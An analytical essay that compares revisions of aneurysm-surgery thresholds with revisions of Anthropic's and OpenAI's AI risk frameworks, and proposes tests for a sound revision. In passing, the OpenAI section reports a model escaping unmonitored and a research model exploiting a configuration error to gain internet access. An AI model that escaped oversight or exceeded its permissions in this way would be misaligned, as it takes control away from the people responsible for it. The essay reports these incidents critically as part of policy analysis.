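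Ruptures have become rarer by a similar proportion. The *Systematic Review* pooled studies whose follow-up began after 2000, when doctors had better drugs for heart and artery disease. Among 3,498 people with aneurysms of 4.0 to 5.5 cm, 0.6% had a rupture over an average of 2.3 years, or about 0.26% a year, compared with 1.0% in the British trial. A decline in smoking probably explains some of the fall, because smokers have about twice the risk of rupture at any given width. The risk of rupture and the break-even risk have both dropped to around a quarter of a percent, so the choice is still close.

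Endovascular repair also looks better when judged by early deaths than it does over a lifetime. In EVAR trial 1, which compared it with open repair in Britain, the survival advantage of endovascular repair disappeared within a few years. After eight years, more people were dying of their aneurysms in the endovascular group than in the open-repair group, mainly because some grafts no longer kept blood out of the weakened section of the artery.

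### The case for waiting until 6.0 cm

Wanhainen argues for delaying repair in men until the aneurysm reaches at least 6.0 cm, mainly because the rupture rate in the NHS screening programme is low, about 0.4% a year at 5.0 to 5.5 cm. In his view, repair isn't necessary just because surgeons can do it safely.

European guidelines already made a similar change for the iliac arteries in 2024, raising the threshold to 4.0 cm. In the three sets of cases Wanhainen presents, ruptured iliac aneurysms typically measured 6 or 7 cm, and only 4% to 10% were under 4 cm. This is reassuring about small iliac aneurysms, but the cases include only aneurysms that ruptured, so they do not show what share of the larger ones stayed intact.

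For the abdominal aorta, the most relevant figures are for men just above the current threshold. The *Systematic Review* cites an analysis by Lancaster and colleagues that gives the risk of rupture over three years. The table converts this to a yearly risk and lists it beside the older estimates from Parkinson and colleagues, whose patients were too frail for surgery.

| Aneurysm width | Lancaster and colleagues | Parkinson and colleagues |
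|---|---|---|
| 5.5–6.0 cm | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 6.1–7.0 cm | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| Above 7.0 cm | 6.6% | 6.3% |

The two sets agree about very large aneurysms but differ fivefold in the size range relevant to the 6.0 cm proposal. The review's pooled figure for large aneurysms is higher still, with 25.7% rupturing over 2.2 years. The review considers this figure biased because people unfit for surgery were overrepresented, and 62% of the patients died from any cause in that time. It could not compare aneurysms just below and just above 5.5 cm, partly because researchers had used twelve different size thresholds.

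A rough calculation shows how much the effect of waiting depends on the rupture risk used. A 5.5 cm aneurysm grows about 0.42 cm a year, so waiting until 6.0 cm postpones surgery by 14 months. Suppose a man would otherwise live another ten years and 90% of ruptures are fatal. At a 0.7% yearly risk, ruptures during those 14 months shorten his life by an average of 26 days. Facing the risk of surgery later offsets about 7 of those days if 1.5% of patients die from it (endovascular repair) and 18 if 4% do (open repair), so waiting shortens his life by 19 or 8 days overall. At a 3.5% yearly risk, waiting shortens it by about four months.

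So even on the low estimate, waiting until 6.0 cm probably doesn't lengthen life. Waiting does spare some men an operation because they die of other causes first, gives the rest fewer years in which a graft can fail, and saves the health service money. These advantages may well justify losing an average of a week or two of life, but not four months. Surgeons need better estimates of the rupture rate in healthy men with aneurysms of 5.5 to 6.0 cm before they change the threshold.

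### The comparison of England and the United States

The evidence most often cited against waiting longer to repair aneurysms is a 2016 comparison of England and the United States by Karthikesalingam and colleagues in the New England Journal of Medicine. Between 2005 and 2012, the average aneurysm measured 6.37 cm at repair in England and 5.83 cm in the United States. The odds of having a repair were about half as high in England as in the United States. England's odds were 2.2 times as high for going to hospital with a rupture and 3.6 times as high for dying from an aneurysm.

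These large differences fit the idea that English surgeons wait too long, but they also fit the idea that English doctors found fewer aneurysms in time. Kessler and colleagues report that about half of patients don't learn they have an aneurysm until it ruptures, and a surgical threshold can't help patients whose aneurysms haven't been found. England began its national screening programme only in 2009, and it took several years to reach the whole country.

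Suppose two countries use the same threshold, and each has 100 people whose aneurysms will rupture without surgery. If doctors find and repair 70 of them in one country and 35 in the other, the second country has half as many repairs and 2.2 times as many ruptures (65 instead of 30). The real ratios for repair and rupture are almost the same. Late discovery would also raise the average width at repair. Late discovery doesn't explain why deaths differed even more than ruptures, but differences in emergency care or in how doctors record causes of death might.

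The comparison is a good reason to find more aneurysms, but it is weaker evidence about when to repair them, because it doesn't follow people with known aneurysms of the same size. It still suggests some caution about the 6.0 cm proposal, since patients who wait longer are more likely to miss scans or become too ill for surgery.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic has changed its thresholds far more often. The table draws mainly on Anthropic's own log of versions.

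| Version | Took effect | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First capability levels, with an implied commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Judgement instead of a fixed sixfold safety margin |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; two separate AI research thresholds |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrower security standard, without protection against some insiders |
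| 3.0 | February 2026 | One AI research threshold; no cyber, radiological or nuclear category; new sabotage category; no implied pause |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer definition of the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New wording for the higher biological threshold |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Further change to the AI research threshold |

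Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy had one AI research threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher and another for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. GovAI explains that version 3.0 kept only the more demanding one. Anthropic also dropped a commitment tied to the lower threshold, which was to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The company now recommends that the whole industry make a strong argument of this kind, but it does not promise to do so itself.

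Cyber was never a formal threshold, but Anthropic had listed it as an ability under active assessment. Version 3.0 dropped it without explanation. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may have come to think a cyberattack was unlikely to be catastrophic. This soon looked like a mistake, because two months later Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview over its hacking ability, and in September OpenAI declared its first Critical model, also in cyber.

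The higher biological threshold has also changed. In version 2.1 it covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. It now covers models that can replace scarce experts, for example in a small, well-funded team. Anthropic said the revision in version 3.3 would track the threat more closely. It isn't obvious whether the revision made the threshold easier or harder to cross, because a model might help an experienced state laboratory a good deal and still be unable to replace its leading specialists.

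The best-known change ended Anthropic's implied commitment to pause, which had always had an exception. Under version 1.0, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was close to causing a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Instead of starting from strong safeguards that it could lower if others didn't match them, Anthropic now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

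Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues for slowing it down and outlines legislation that would include speed limits. Anthropic also plans a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

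The November pause shows that a company can act without a rule that forces it to, but outsiders can't predict when it will do so again. A published threshold gives them something to hold the company to, just as a patient under surveillance knows what scan result will lead doctors to offer an operation.

### OpenAI's two rewrites

OpenAI (2025) said in February that it would refine its thresholds later in the year, and it published the first major rewrite of its framework in April. The 2023 version had four levels, from Low to Critical, and the new one kept only High and Critical.

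Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model with more than a medium risk. Now it would release a high-risk model if it had taken suitable precautions, and would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar. The first change was smaller than it sounds, because the old rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a highly capable model if its safeguards were good enough. The provision about rivals loosened the policy more.

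OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, saying its risks didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. The old Critical level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, and it is hard to see why such a model couldn't cause severe harm.

Another change made a threshold easier to reach. In 2023, one way for a model to count as Critical in cyber was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. Since 2025, doing this in many hardened critical systems has been enough. OpenAI judged that Astra met this new condition, though no model could realistically have met the old one.

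*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the 2025 framework still did not specify the responses to Critical thresholds, its highest level. While OpenAI was holding Astra back, it therefore had to work out what safeguards the model needed.

OpenAI announced a second rewrite on 18 August 2026, eleven days after it said Astra might be Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the existing document dated from 2023. The Hugging Face incident had also exposed a weakness in how OpenAI applied the document. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

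OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework yet, but it has already changed its safety procedures. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes a company document from 18 November that requires models to pass a safety review before moving from research to staff use, and again before public release. OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI was still using the old levels in November, when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cyber and High in biology and AI self-improvement.

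The delay also matters outside the company. The document OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European requirements applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026), so a change to the framework could alter what the company tells regulators it will do.

### Good and bad reasons for a change

New evidence about risk is the best reason to move a threshold, and the 6.0 cm proposal is based on such evidence. The clearest example in AI is OpenAI's decision to extend its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident.

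A safer or cheaper intervention is also a good reason to revise a threshold, and it should usually lead to earlier action. After OpenAI built its new monitoring system, for example, it required the system for all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluation of models at least as capable as Sol, which it rated High, instead of reserving it for Critical models. Similarly, as misuse filters get better at letting legitimate work through, developers could reasonably use them on less capable models.

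Clarifying vague wording is harmless if it leaves the same models on the same side of the threshold. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, which specified that AI progress itself had to double, seems to be such a clarification. It ruled out a reading under which models would have crossed the threshold sooner, but GovAI's account of the policy's history supports Anthropic's claim that the new wording states what the company had originally meant.

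Competition is a serious consideration for AI developers but has no real counterpart in surgery, because a patient's risk of rupture doesn't depend on what other hospitals do. If one AI company stops and its rivals carry on, the world may be no safer. That affects how a company should respond to danger, but it is no reason to think the danger begins at a higher level of capability. A developer persuaded by this argument could still keep its threshold, disclose that a model had crossed it, and explain why it was going ahead. Anthropic's risk reports make that possible, so the competitive argument for version 3.0 supports dropping the pause much better than it supports removing the lower AI research threshold.

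### Did the rules change because they began to bind?

The companies say their early thresholds were provisional. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it had created its framework to guide planning, well before models approached these abilities. Anthropic calls its policy a living document, and came to see detailed safeguards for distant capability levels as "overly rigid". GovAI broadly agrees, and thinks the industry shouldn't settle on one approach too early. The 5.5 cm limit was also chosen before there were any results.

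Critics reply that rules tend to change just when they would become hard to comply with, and some of the dates fit this pattern. Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before first applying it. On 10 February 2026 it said that ruling out the entry-level researcher threshold was becoming increasingly difficult, and two weeks later it removed the threshold. It introduced the new wording of the biological threshold shortly before Mythos 5, a model it found harder than earlier ones to place relative to that threshold.

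Timing alone doesn't prove the critics right. People discover that a rule is badly worded when they try to apply it, and they are likely to do that when a model gets close to the threshold. Coincidence also explains some of the pattern. Anthropic put five versions into effect between late February and early July 2026, so any model it released in that period would have come out no more than six weeks after a revision. The timing of the biological change is therefore weak evidence. The changes in May 2025 and February 2026 are more suspicious, because Anthropic revised its policy much less often before then.

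The direction of the changes may be more informative. If a company revises its thresholds only in response to evidence, some revisions should make them stricter and some looser, and outsiders shouldn't be able to predict which will come next. A run of changes that all reduce the company's obligations would suggest another motive. But if the first thresholds were deliberately cautious, better evidence would also tend to justify loosening them. A company that wants to rely on this explanation should state how cautious a threshold is when first setting it.

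The record on this measure is mixed. Anthropic added thresholds in version 2.1 and gave its trust more power over outside reviews in version 3.2. According to GovAI, version 3.0 weakened promises about future safeguards but left existing ones in place. OpenAI made its Critical cyber threshold easier to reach, then judged Astra by that threshold even though it had already announced a rewrite. The critics' case is strongest for Anthropic's lower AI research threshold, which the company removed when its models were close to crossing it. Anthropic mainly cited competition and incentives, and offered no new evidence that such models were safe.

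Anthropic had separately promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 before removing the threshold. Readers therefore still got some of the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required.

### Tests for a sound revision

The most useful safeguard is to state beforehand what evidence would move the threshold. For the 6.0 cm proposal, surgeons could agree to raise the threshold if the yearly risk of rupture in healthy men with aneurysms of 5.5 to 6.0 cm proved to be below 1%. Four ruptures in 1,000 patient-years would meet that standard with 95% confidence. With 20 ruptures, the proposal would fail, and it would be hard to change the standard afterwards.

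A developer could make a similar commitment about biology. It might agree to raise its threshold for novices only after a laboratory trial found no doubling of their success, and only if the trial had a 90% chance of detecting one. It might also agree to lower the threshold if a trial found a doubling with a model rated as safe. Because models improve quickly, the developer would also need to say how long each result stays valid.

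A revision should also keep the definition of danger separate from the response to it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy changed the categories, the thresholds and the commitments together, which made it hard to see which reason supported which change. A company that finds a safeguard too burdensome can say so and replace it without changing the threshold.

When a company revises a threshold, readers need to know what difference the change makes. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most new versions of its policy, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on policy changes. But a marked-up copy shows only which words changed. Assessing the latest few models under both the old and new wording, and publishing both sets of results, would be more informative. If a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, the company should have to explain why that model doesn't need the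 safeguards.

Developers should finish assessing a model under the rules in force when the assessment began, as OpenAI did with Astra, so that the results can't influence the rules. Investigators in a clinical trial fix the main outcome before they see the results for the same reason. A company that finds a serious flaw in its rules partway through can publish the result under both the old and the revised rules.

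These restrictions can reasonably be lighter for changes that add protection. A developer that discovers a new danger should tighten its threshold the same day, because it can remove most safeguards later if they prove unnecessary. Before loosening a threshold, it could publish the proposal, wait three months for outside comments and get approval from people who don't profit from the next release. At Anthropic, the trust already has to approve the choice of outside reviewers, but the policy gives it only a consulting role in changes to the thresholds.
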